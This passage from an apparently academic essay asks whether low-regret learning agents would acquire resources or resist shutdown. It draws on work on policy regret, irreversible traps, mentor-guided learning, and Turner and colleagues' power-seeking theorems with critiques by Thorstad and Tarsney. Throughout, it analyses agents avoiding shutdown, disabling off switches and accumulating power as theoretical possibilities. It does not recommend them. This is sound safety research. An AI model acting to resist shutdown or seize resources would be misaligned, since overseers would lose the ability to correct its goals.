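The difference returns when opponents do react quickly. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Players that minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, they earn 0.6 each, yet their external regret grows in proportion to T because it counts the gain from defecting and leaves out the retaliation that would follow.

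Liu and colleagues propose a form of policy regret that includes such retaliation and allows comparators that react to events. They prove that no learner can keep this regret low unless the comparator's strategy changes slowly over time and neither the comparator nor the opponents have perfect recall. Limiting how many rounds a player looks back isn't enough. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either side defected in the previous round looks back only one round, but a single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially, a condition that a permanent machine also violates.

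*Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) shows that low regret doesn't determine how high a learner's payoff is. In one example, two options have payoffs of sin t and −sin t, so each averages zero over time. A standard no-regret rule also averages zero, while three rules that lack its guarantee average between 0.18 and 0.33 by adjusting to the cycle. But no learner in the comparison can affect the options' payoffs, so the result doesn't address whether a policy gets credit for changing the future. External and policy regret agree in such a setting, and there is nothing for the learner to acquire. The paper leaves environments that respond to the learner for future work.

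### Which guarantees can carry the argument

Low regret supports a conclusion about acquisition only if it is policy regret, or external regret in a setting where the two agree. We can't tell whether this condition holds from the algorithm's name alone. For example, EXP3 must build the second machine in almost every long episode if its options are whole-episode policies and the environment resets between episodes. But if it chooses between "work" and "build" at each step of a single life, it can meet its regret bound without ever completing a second machine.

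Guarantees for resetting environments, such as those for UCB and UBEV, therefore qualify. So do batched guarantees, if resources wear out quickly relative to the length of the run and the comparator class contains a policy that renews them. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) widens that class to whole policies that can depend on the history within an episode, and scores each one against the response the opponent would settle into after facing it for m episodes. A comparator can then get credit for what it builds during an episode and for how it changes the opponent's response.

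When resources are permanent and the agent has only one life, regret has to compare the learner with a policy that the agent could have followed from the start, as Kosoy's definition does. By this standard, the learner that never builds a second machine accumulates regret of almost 1 per step. This standard is also the hardest to meet, because one early action can make the comparator's reward permanently unattainable.

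## Whether low regret is possible when mistakes are permanent

A one-off loss, such as two steps spent on a second machine that turns out to be useless, doesn't prevent low regret, because the loss never grows. Low regret is harder to achieve when an attempt can do damage that keeps reducing reward. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time whatever the agent does next. Permanent shutdown is a trap for an agent that would otherwise have kept earning reward. An agent can also fall into a trap by waiting, for instance if a rival takes the only site where a larger workshop could be built.

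### Two worlds that look alike

Suppose an agent runs a workshop that earns 1/2 per step and has a standing offer to merge with a neighbouring firm. The agent can accept at any time but can never undo the merger. From then on, it earns 1 per step in the world where the neighbour is honest and 0 in the world where the neighbour is a fraud. Before merging, the agent can't observe anything that distinguishes the two worlds.

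Let τ be the number of steps before the agent merges, with τ = T if it never does.

| World | Best policy | Best policy's reward | Learner's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest neighbour | Merge at once | T | τ/2 + (T − τ) | τ/2 |
| Fraudulent neighbour | Never merge | T/2 | τ/2 | (T − τ)/2 |

The two regrets add up to T/2 for every τ. A learner may choose τ at random, but τ has the same distribution in both worlds because the learner's observations are the same until it merges. Its expected regrets therefore also add up to T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that merges at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise never merges has an expected regret of 250 in each world, and no learner has a lower worst-case expected regret.

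Arora and colleagues' impossibility theorem needed a new environment for each learner. Here the same two worlds defeat every learner, and each is a simple MDP with two states. Kosoy's own example is harsher because the agent has no safe option. One action keeps the reward at 1, the other brings 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The merger example shows that having a safe option doesn't solve the problem. Waiting avoids the fraud, but in the honest world it loses as much reward as merging does in the fraudulent one.

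The same problem arises when an agent could cut a wire that leads either to its off switch or to its power supply. In such cases, no learner can satisfy premise 3, that the learner has low regret, in both worlds. A proof that every low-regret learner merges when the neighbour is honest would then be vacuously true. The argument applies to an actual learner only if we rule out one of the worlds or give the learner some way to tell them apart.

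### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Resets solve the problem. If the merger lasts only until the end of a 1,000-step episode, the agent can try it once. If the neighbour is fraudulent, the agent loses 500 units in that episode and nothing afterwards. If the neighbour is honest, low regret requires the agent to merge in nearly every episode. But the agent has to be ruined at least once to learn that a neighbour is fraudulent. Kosoy considers that unacceptable for tasks such as flying a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless a simulation can capture everything that matters.

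The other common assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other, supports the argument about resources but weakens the one about shutdown. It rules out permanent shutdown, which an agent has the strongest reason to resist. If the agent can always reach the state with a second machine, it loses reward at every step by never going there, so low regret requires it to go. But suppose the agent can also return to its earlier position within 50 steps of any setback, on average. It then loses at most about 50 units of reward from a single shutdown. Over a million steps, a regret bound of 3√T allows a loss of 3,000 units, so the agent can accept that shutdown and stay well within the bound. Low regret requires it to prevent shutdowns only if they recur often enough for the total loss to grow in proportion to T, and if it would lose less reward by preventing them than by accepting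 them.

Another way to avoid penalizing past mistakes is to compare the learner with the best policy from its present position. After merging with the fraud, the agent earns 0 whatever it does, so by this standard it is doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues group this approach with resets for that reason. The standard has the same flaw as external regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to meet it in sufficiently general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

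### Agents that try everything

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make this lenient standard precise for very general learners. They compare the discounted reward an agent can expect from its present position with the most that any policy could get from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this difference tends to zero in every environment in a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the difference averaged over time tends to zero. They acknowledge that an agent that led itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal.

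Even so, the standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under any computable discounting, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all environments that a computer program could generate without randomness. Weakly asymptotically optimal policies exist for some kinds of discounting, including the usual geometric kind, but no computer program can carry them out.

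In the proof for the strong version, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. In another world, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" makes that action give 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so it gets at most 1/2 per step, while the best policy is worth at least 3/4 after discounting. The missed policy resembles an acquiring one because it gives up reward for a long time to secure more later.

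Agents that explore at random can avoid this result because it covers only deterministic policies, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time.

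The same persistence is dangerous if exploration can destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the agent's expected reward from its present position does not approach the maximum possible (the "No Heaven" assumption).

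The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence of actions. Everything it had seen would still be consistent with a world in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, and by the No Heaven assumption it always has something to gain. So if the opportunity keeps returning, the agent never stops repeating the sequence. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

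Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption. They also note that low regret against the best policy from the start is a much more demanding standard than asymptotic optimality.

The theorem applies to any event, not only destruction. If the event is "the agent takes over the neighbouring firm", an agent that explores this much will either take over the firm at some point or lose every recognisable opportunity to do so. Such a takeover would be poor evidence for instrumental power-seeking, because the same agent will also try giving its workshop away. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between an agent that can't destroy itself because someone has confined it and one that has made itself indestructible. Cohen and colleagues have the first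 kind in mind when they argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction must have lost much of its normal capacity.

### Caution without a mentor

An agent might instead avoid anything too unfamiliar. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees a new input in every round and chooses between two actions. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow a policy it learned earlier, which gives a reward of at most 1 but with no lower limit. This policy does well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

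Exploring by always following the old policy in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar ones infinite. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm instead abstains whenever an input is further than ln T from familiar ones, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that distance is about 14. Within it, the algorithm divides inputs into small regions, tries the old policy in each, and permanently abstains in regions where the evidence shows that the policy does harm.

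If n numbers describe an input, the algorithm's regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus the expected number of inputs beyond the limit. This is low regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With n = 1 and every constant set to 1, the main term takes about 25 million rounds to fall below the trivial bound of 1 per round. If all inputs lie at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

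This agent can turn down every highly unfamiliar opportunity and still have low regret, because such opportunities make up a vanishing share of the total. But the result has little bearing on lasting resources, because the agent's actions don't affect later inputs, so it can't accumulate anything. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no inescapable traps. A loss of T units ruins a run of T rounds but is negligible over a long enough run. They also assume that abstaining is harmless. In the merger example, by contrast, the agent loses 1/2 per step by refusing the offer if the neighbour is honest, so caution alone can't guarantee low regret.

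### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it must also have a probability greater than some number ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The agent needs a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, one of which must be true.

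At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It drops hypotheses that have become too improbable. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses, and if any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

The merger example shows why this works. Suppose that on each delegated step the advisor merges with probability 0.05 if the neighbour is honest, and never merges if the neighbour is a fraud. If the neighbour is honest, the merger happens after 20 delegated steps on average, and the agent loses about 10 units of reward by waiting. If 270 delegated steps pass without a merger, the agent can safely conclude that the neighbour is a fraud, because the chance of waiting that long with an honest neighbour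 is about one in a million. Over a million steps, the agent's regret is about 10 if the neighbour is honest and zero if the neighbour is a fraud, instead of at least 250,000 in one of the two cases.

In the general theorem, the regret bound grows with the three-quarters power of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows with its fourth root. A horizon 16 times as long therefore multiplies the regret bound by 8 and the number of delegations by 2. The regret bound is loose, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about nine units each, it becomes informative only beyond a horizon of roughly 280 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

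### Learning from a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world rarely meets the same situation twice, so it can't ask about each one separately. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Its reward in each round is the chance of getting through that round safely, and its overall score is the product of these chances. A small average risk is not good enough, because an agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk in each round has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The paper therefore requires the total regret, not just the regret per round, to tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

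Access to a mentor isn't enough to make low regret possible when mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, which means almost certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe. This holds even if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, an assumption they call local generalisation. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent never asks about most of them. The agent has to guess in those regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

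Low regret is easier to achieve if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and would be simple enough to learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent then learns to predict the mentor's actions, and asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the predicted action. If a single number describes the situation, then over T rounds regret falls roughly as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent would have a regret of 0.01 and ask 100,000 questions over a million rounds.

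The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, under similar assumptions. The 2025 paper measures policy regret against the mentor alone, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

The proof splits this regret into two parts. Action-based regret compares the mentor's actions with the agent's in the states the agent visits, much as external regret does. State-based regret accounts for the better states the mentor might have reached. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe reliably enough keeps both parts small, because it rarely takes actions that would lead it away from the states the mentor would reach.

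If n numbers describe a state, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 for n = 1 but over 500,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations.

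### Whether the learner stops where the mentor stops

A learner with low regret against a mentor can still acquire more than the mentor would, because the regret bound limits only how far the learner falls short. If the neighbour is honest and the mentor never merges, a learner that merges at once has a regret of −T/2, which satisfies any bound.

Any limit on acquisition must come from the algorithm. The agent in the 2025 paper never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it cannot discover that merging would yield more reward. With n = 1, the number of steps on which it acts differently than the mentor would in its place grows only as T^(1/4), or about 30 steps in a million before constants and logarithms. Apart from errors, this agent acquires about as much as its mentor.

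Other agents that learn from mentors can outperform them. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper also introduces Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor but otherwise maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. It did better than a weak mentor in a simple test environment. The guarantee does not rule out Mentee acquiring more resources than the mentor if that is how to do better.

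Kosoy's agent can end up doing almost always what its advisor does only occasionally. The theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy, so if the advisor expands the workshop 5% of the time and expanding is best, the agent has to learn to expand almost always. Its algorithm restricts it to actions the advisor sometimes takes, unless it has wrongly dropped the true hypothesis. But this restriction applies to each action separately, so the agent could buy fifty machines in a row even if the advisor has only bought one occasionally.

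The guarantee of low regret can depend on an advisor who already resists shutdown. If reward stops when someone switches the agent off for good, shutdown is a trap, so an advisor who never enters traps must never permit an avoidable shutdown. If disabling the off switch is the best action in the long run, the advisor must also sometimes disable it. A human advisor who leaves the switch alone on principle then fails both conditions, and the regret bound no longer applies.

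### What prior knowledge can do

A natural reply is that any sensible agent would know something about mergers or wires before it had to decide, so it wouldn't be as ignorant as the impossibility proofs require. Kosoy accepts that the problem can't be solved without prior knowledge, but considers this a modest requirement because people already have the knowledge for any task they can do themselves. The challenge is to transfer that knowledge to the agent.

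The agent can still achieve low regret if it knows a safe way to find out which world it is in. Suppose it can audit the neighbour's books while it keeps working, and each audit takes one step and independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the agent follows the majority of 27 audits, its chance of choosing wrongly is at most about one in a million, and its expected regret over a million steps is at most about 14. Low regret then requires the agent to merge if the neighbour is honest.

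If knowledge makes one world more likely without ruling out the other, average regret grows more slowly but still in proportion to T. An agent that is 99% sure that the neighbour is honest maximises its expected reward by merging at once. If the neighbour is a fraud, the agent's regret is T/2, however unlikely that was, so its regret averaged over its beliefs is 0.005T. This loss is small per step, but keeping it that small still restricts behaviour, because any learner with an average this low must merge, on average, within about the first 1% of its life if the neighbour is honest.

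Good reasoning from prior beliefs can also lead an agent to miss a permanent gain. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always get a reward of 1/2 per step. Another action gives no reward until some unknown date and 1 per step after that, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent should be about 99% sure that the date will never come, and another attempt would lower its expected value to at most 0.46, so it stops trying. If the date was step 200, the agent misses out on an extra 1/2 per step from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider this caution reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

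The reply therefore does not defend premise 3, because its conclusion is about agents that maximise expected reward rather than learners with low regret. An agent with good prior knowledge may well acquire resources or prevent its own shutdown despite the risk of a trap, but it does so because it expects this to increase its reward.

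## What the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal policies

Premise 2 is that an acquiring policy earns more than any policy that does not acquire. In the examples so far, this was true because of the rewards we chose. A general argument has to show that acquiring is best for many reward functions. The main formal support comes from Turner and colleagues, who fix an environment, leave its rewards open, and count how many reward functions favour each of the agent's options. Their theorems apply only to policies that are exactly optimal, and whether they extend to nearly optimal agents is a separate question.

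### The power of a state

Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut itself down, go left or go right, and it can never return to the start. Shutdown is a terminal state, where the agent stays forever. Going left leads through an entrance to a room with two states. The agent can remain in one of them, but can visit the other only every second step. Going right leads to a similar room in which the agent can remain in either state.

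Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their exact measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward attainable from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the rest into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

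Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If the shutdown state has reward x, an agent there gets x at every step, so V(s) − R(s) is γx/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ gives x, which averages 1/2. In the right room, the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
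|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 |
| Left room | Stay, or visit the other state every second step | 0.59 (at γ = 0.9) |
| Right room | Stay in either state | 2/3 |

If an agent can settle in any of n states, each one step away, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Each additional state therefore adds less than the one before, from 1/6 for the second to less than 0.01 for the eleventh.

These POWER values depend on how likely each reward function is. If every reward function with nonzero probability rewards only the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest possible POWER. To claim that shutdown generally gives an agent less power, Turner and colleagues need to compare options without assuming which reward functions are likely.

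### What "most reward functions" means

The power-seeking theorems use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions obtained by permuting which states receive which rewards. Suppose an agent can settle in shutdown or in either of two working states, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. The orbit then has six members. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a working state gets it in the other four.

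In the paper's sense, a statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the larger set of options as strictly favour the smaller one. Members that favour neither are not counted. The paper extends this definition to probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits are defined in the same way.

"Most" can therefore mean no more than a tie. In the eight-state example, a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else has eight versions, one for each state. Three favour going right, three favour going left, and two favour neither. The right room has an advantage only in other orbits, such as those with two rewarded states. For example, going right is better if the rewards are in one right-room state and the left-room state where the agent can't remain. Swapping the two rooms' rewards makes going left and going right equally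 good.

The proof uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the left room's rewards are 0.9 in the state where the agent can remain and 0.2 in the other, while the right room's rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. A patient agent goes left and earns 0.9 per step. We then exchange the two rooms' rewards, state by state. Because the agent has every option in the right room that it has in the left, going right is now worth at least as much as going left was before, and going left is worth at most as much as going right was. So if left was strictly better before the swap, right is strictly better after it.

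Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions that favour left have the same partner. Therefore, at least as many members of every orbit favour right as favour left.

### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 applies this reasoning to a choice between two actions. One action must offer a copy of everything the other offers, meaning that relabelling pairs of states turns each possible future after the smaller action into a possible future after the larger one. Two further conditions give two conclusions:

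- If the agent can't return to its present state after the smaller action, the larger action leads to at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by choosing one of these actions (or an equivalent one) now, the larger action is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If the larger action also has an option that has no counterpart and is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going right meets all these conditions relative to going left. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also suggests that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because that would reduce its options.

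But the match has to be exact, including its timing. If the way to the right room took one step longer, no relabelling would match the futures on the left with futures on the right. Proposition 6.9 therefore rarely applies to acquiring resources, which usually takes time, as it did in the carpentry workshop.

### Long-run reward and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by using only long-run average reward. This average depends on the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state. The paper calls these shares a recurrent state distribution. In the left room, for example, the agent can spend all its time in one state or half its time in each.

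The theorem compares two sets of these distributions. It applies when the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and when every distribution outside both sets that is strictly best for some reward function shares no states with the distributions inside them. In every orbit, policies that maximise average reward then end up in the larger set for at least as many reward functions as in the smaller. In some orbits they do so for strictly more reward functions, provided the larger set also contains a distribution that has no counterpart in the smaller set and is strictly best for some reward function.

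Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, policies that maximise average reward tend to end up somewhere other than the chosen state. If there is a third, the opposite tendency can't hold. The agent may still pass through the chosen state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without stopping there. But it can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where moving towards a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and moving away leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

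The conclusions of these theorems depend on how many options the agent has, not on how productive those options are. In the carpentry example, the agent can settle in the small workshop or the large one. Each is a single state, so exchanging their rewards produces a tie, and the theorems don't imply that the agent will tend to expand. Expansion was worthwhile there because of the particular rewards, which were twice as high in the large workshop. If the agent could settle into any of three products in the large workshop and either of two in the small one, then by Theorem 6.13 optimal policies would tend to expand, however long the building work took.

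### When gaining power is a detour

Optimal agents do not always tend to choose actions that give them more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post that corrects an earlier interpretation of the theorems, gives a similar example. A student can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career but also leaves college open afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power because all three careers remain available. But if only careers carry reward and each is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three, since going to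 trade school first would only delay the best career. The post credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with noticing the problem.

Going to trade school unnecessarily delays the student by a fixed amount of time, which low regret allows, but going straight to college when the third career is best reduces reward for the rest of the student's life. Suppose the student learns which career is best only after choosing a school. To have low policy regret under every reward function, a learner must then almost always start at trade school, although this is optimal for only a third of reward functions. In the long run, a learner that starts there earns 3/4 per step on average, compared with 2/3 for one that starts at college, and these are the two POWER values. POWER thus measures how valuable options are to an agent that will learn its rewards only after choosing between them.

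An agent that already knows its rewards often does better to give up power. Suppose it is in a hall, where it can stay or go through one of four doors, each leading to a separate room it can never leave. With uniformly distributed rewards, the hall's long-run POWER is 5/6, while each room's is 1/2. Yet leaving the hall is best for four reward functions in five. Corollary 6.14 correctly implies that the agent will tend to leave the hall.

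### From counting reward functions to regret

Average reward is the right measure for connecting these theorems to low regret, because one-off losses don't change the long-run average or stop regret from being low. But the theorems don't show how much better the favoured policies are. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 produce the same counts as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the first three differ by at most 0.002 per step. To estimate the gap, we have to know or assume something about the sizes of the rewards.

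Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and the right room at the start of each long episode, with independent uniform rewards. The right room is better for two thirds of reward functions, but by less than 0.1 per step for about 10% of all reward functions. If the learner's regret averages 0.01 per step, the counting argument from the machine examples then gives:

| Share of reward functions | What low regret requires |
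|---|---|
| 57% | Enters the right room in at least 90% of episodes |
| 24% | Shuts itself down in at least 90% of episodes |
| 19% | Neither |

For almost a quarter of these reward functions, low regret therefore forces the learner to do the opposite of what the argument predicts. The share would be smaller with more states to settle in. With 99 working states and one shutdown state, shutdown is best for only 1% of reward functions. The 2021 theorems guarantee only that shutdown isn't best for more reward functions than staying on is, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work whether more possible swaps guarantee a larger majority.

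Another problem is that the theorems apply most naturally to irreversible choices, which can be traps that make low regret unattainable. Making every choice reversible removes the traps, but it also removes long-run differences in POWER between reachable states, because the agent can always go back. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Theorem 6.13 can still show where the agent tends to settle, but shutdown is no longer permanent. Resets avoid both problems, because a choice can be irreversible within an episode without lasting beyond it.

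### Which reward function the agent will have

An agent follows its own reward function, and the other reward functions in the orbit don't affect what it does. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of permuted rewards. In his example, shutdown gives a reward of 3, the two states in the left room give 2 each, the two in the right room give 1 each, and everything else gives 0. Shutdown is strictly best by average reward for only about 19% of the permutations of these numbers. But the agent has the original rewards, so it shuts itself down.

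The count helps to predict behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other permutations of its values. Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most permutations of his values would favour a crime, yet he would hardly be more likely to commit one. An AI system trained with reasonable care might likewise be very unlikely to end up with permuted values.

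Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. Without one, the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

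This is a strong objection to premise 2. If we know the reward function, we can work out directly whether acquiring is best, so we don't need the orbit. If we don't know it, the count is a good guide only to the extent that we consider the permuted versions about equally likely. A regret bound doesn't help us judge how likely they are, because it applies to whatever reward function the learner has.

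### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Avoiding shutdown is also much less extreme than what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", in which many intelligent agents pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He considers two ways to argue from the theorems to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

One argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe is that agents will take as many resources as possible to keep their options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may favour keeping options open but points out that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent may also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The other argument relies on the definition of power. But an agent with high POWER, as the theorems define it,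 is only in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to save whales or drink green tea.

How much one agent's power reduces another's depends on what they want. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it, so all of them have complete power over the order at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person's power would limit another's.

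Thorstad also objects that shutdown avoidance belongs to a later step of the argument. It helps explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. This is fair, though avoiding shutdown is also a problem in less extreme cases. Turner and colleagues consider designers who notice that an agent is misbehaving and hope to switch it off. If the agent prevents this, the designers lose a way to correct any mistake in its reward function, including mistakes unrelated to power.

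### What counts as a state

Because the theorems count options, their conclusions depend on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad uses this in a simple remedy that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave once it enters. The agent can move freely among these states, but they contain only harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, so entering it is optimal for most reward functions. For instance, if the agent can settle in any of 5 working states or 95 dream states, and each is equally likely to be the best, then entering Dreamland is optimal with 95% probability.

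Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, the threat is easy to fix. If they would instead recognise that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, then the number of states predicts their behaviour poorly, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also loses its support.

*MDPs are not subjective*, a post by Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), first author on the 2021 paper, gives a partial reply. It argues that the way an agent encodes states and actions determines which MDP describes it, so we can't add states at will. In Pac-Man, optimal policies would tend to die immediately if the game-over screen with the red ghost corresponded to "5 googolplex states" that reward functions could distinguish, but the claim that it does is a false claim about a particular encoding.

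This answers the complaint that the counts are arbitrary, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. A designer could build a system whose encoding distinguishes 95 dream states, and most permutations of its rewards would then favour Dreamland. But if the actual reward function gave every dream state the same low reward, the agent would still stay out.

An example from online debate over the theorems shows that their implications can depend on how states are described. Suppose an agent's first action decides whether its robot stays on. A log then records the agent's next nine choices between two buttons, even if the robot is off, and the log affects nothing else in the world. If each complete log counts as a separate final state, there are 2⁹ = 512 final states with the robot on and 512 with it off, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

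One response is that most reward functions over these 1,024 states are very strange, since they reward particular sequences of button presses. If rewards depend only on what happens to the robot, all 512 logs with the robot off count as one outcome again, and the usual tendency returns. Another response is that a normal record, such as a security camera's, would stop showing the agent's choices once it was switched off. Both are reasonable, but accepting the first means conceding something to the critics, because the prediction then rests on assumptions about which reward functions are realistic, perhaps the simpler ones, rather than on a count of all permutations.

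### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by replacing MDPs with finite decision trees, in which an agent's successive choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. We can treat such a tree as one episode. The agent maximises expected utility and may value the final outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about its goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

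In this model, an agent with more power can choose from a larger set of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards outcomes it prefers, the agent almost surely chooses the larger set. Tarsney suggests that surviving often enlarges the set in this way, because a surviving agent could usually produce the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

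But most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling outcomes, as the MDP theorems do. If the larger set contains the smaller after relabelling, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger, but not necessarily more likely. For example, suppose one action gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second action offers the first action's lottery with A and B swapped, plus one more lottery. Yet the agent takes the second action only if it prefers B to A, which is as likely as the reverse.

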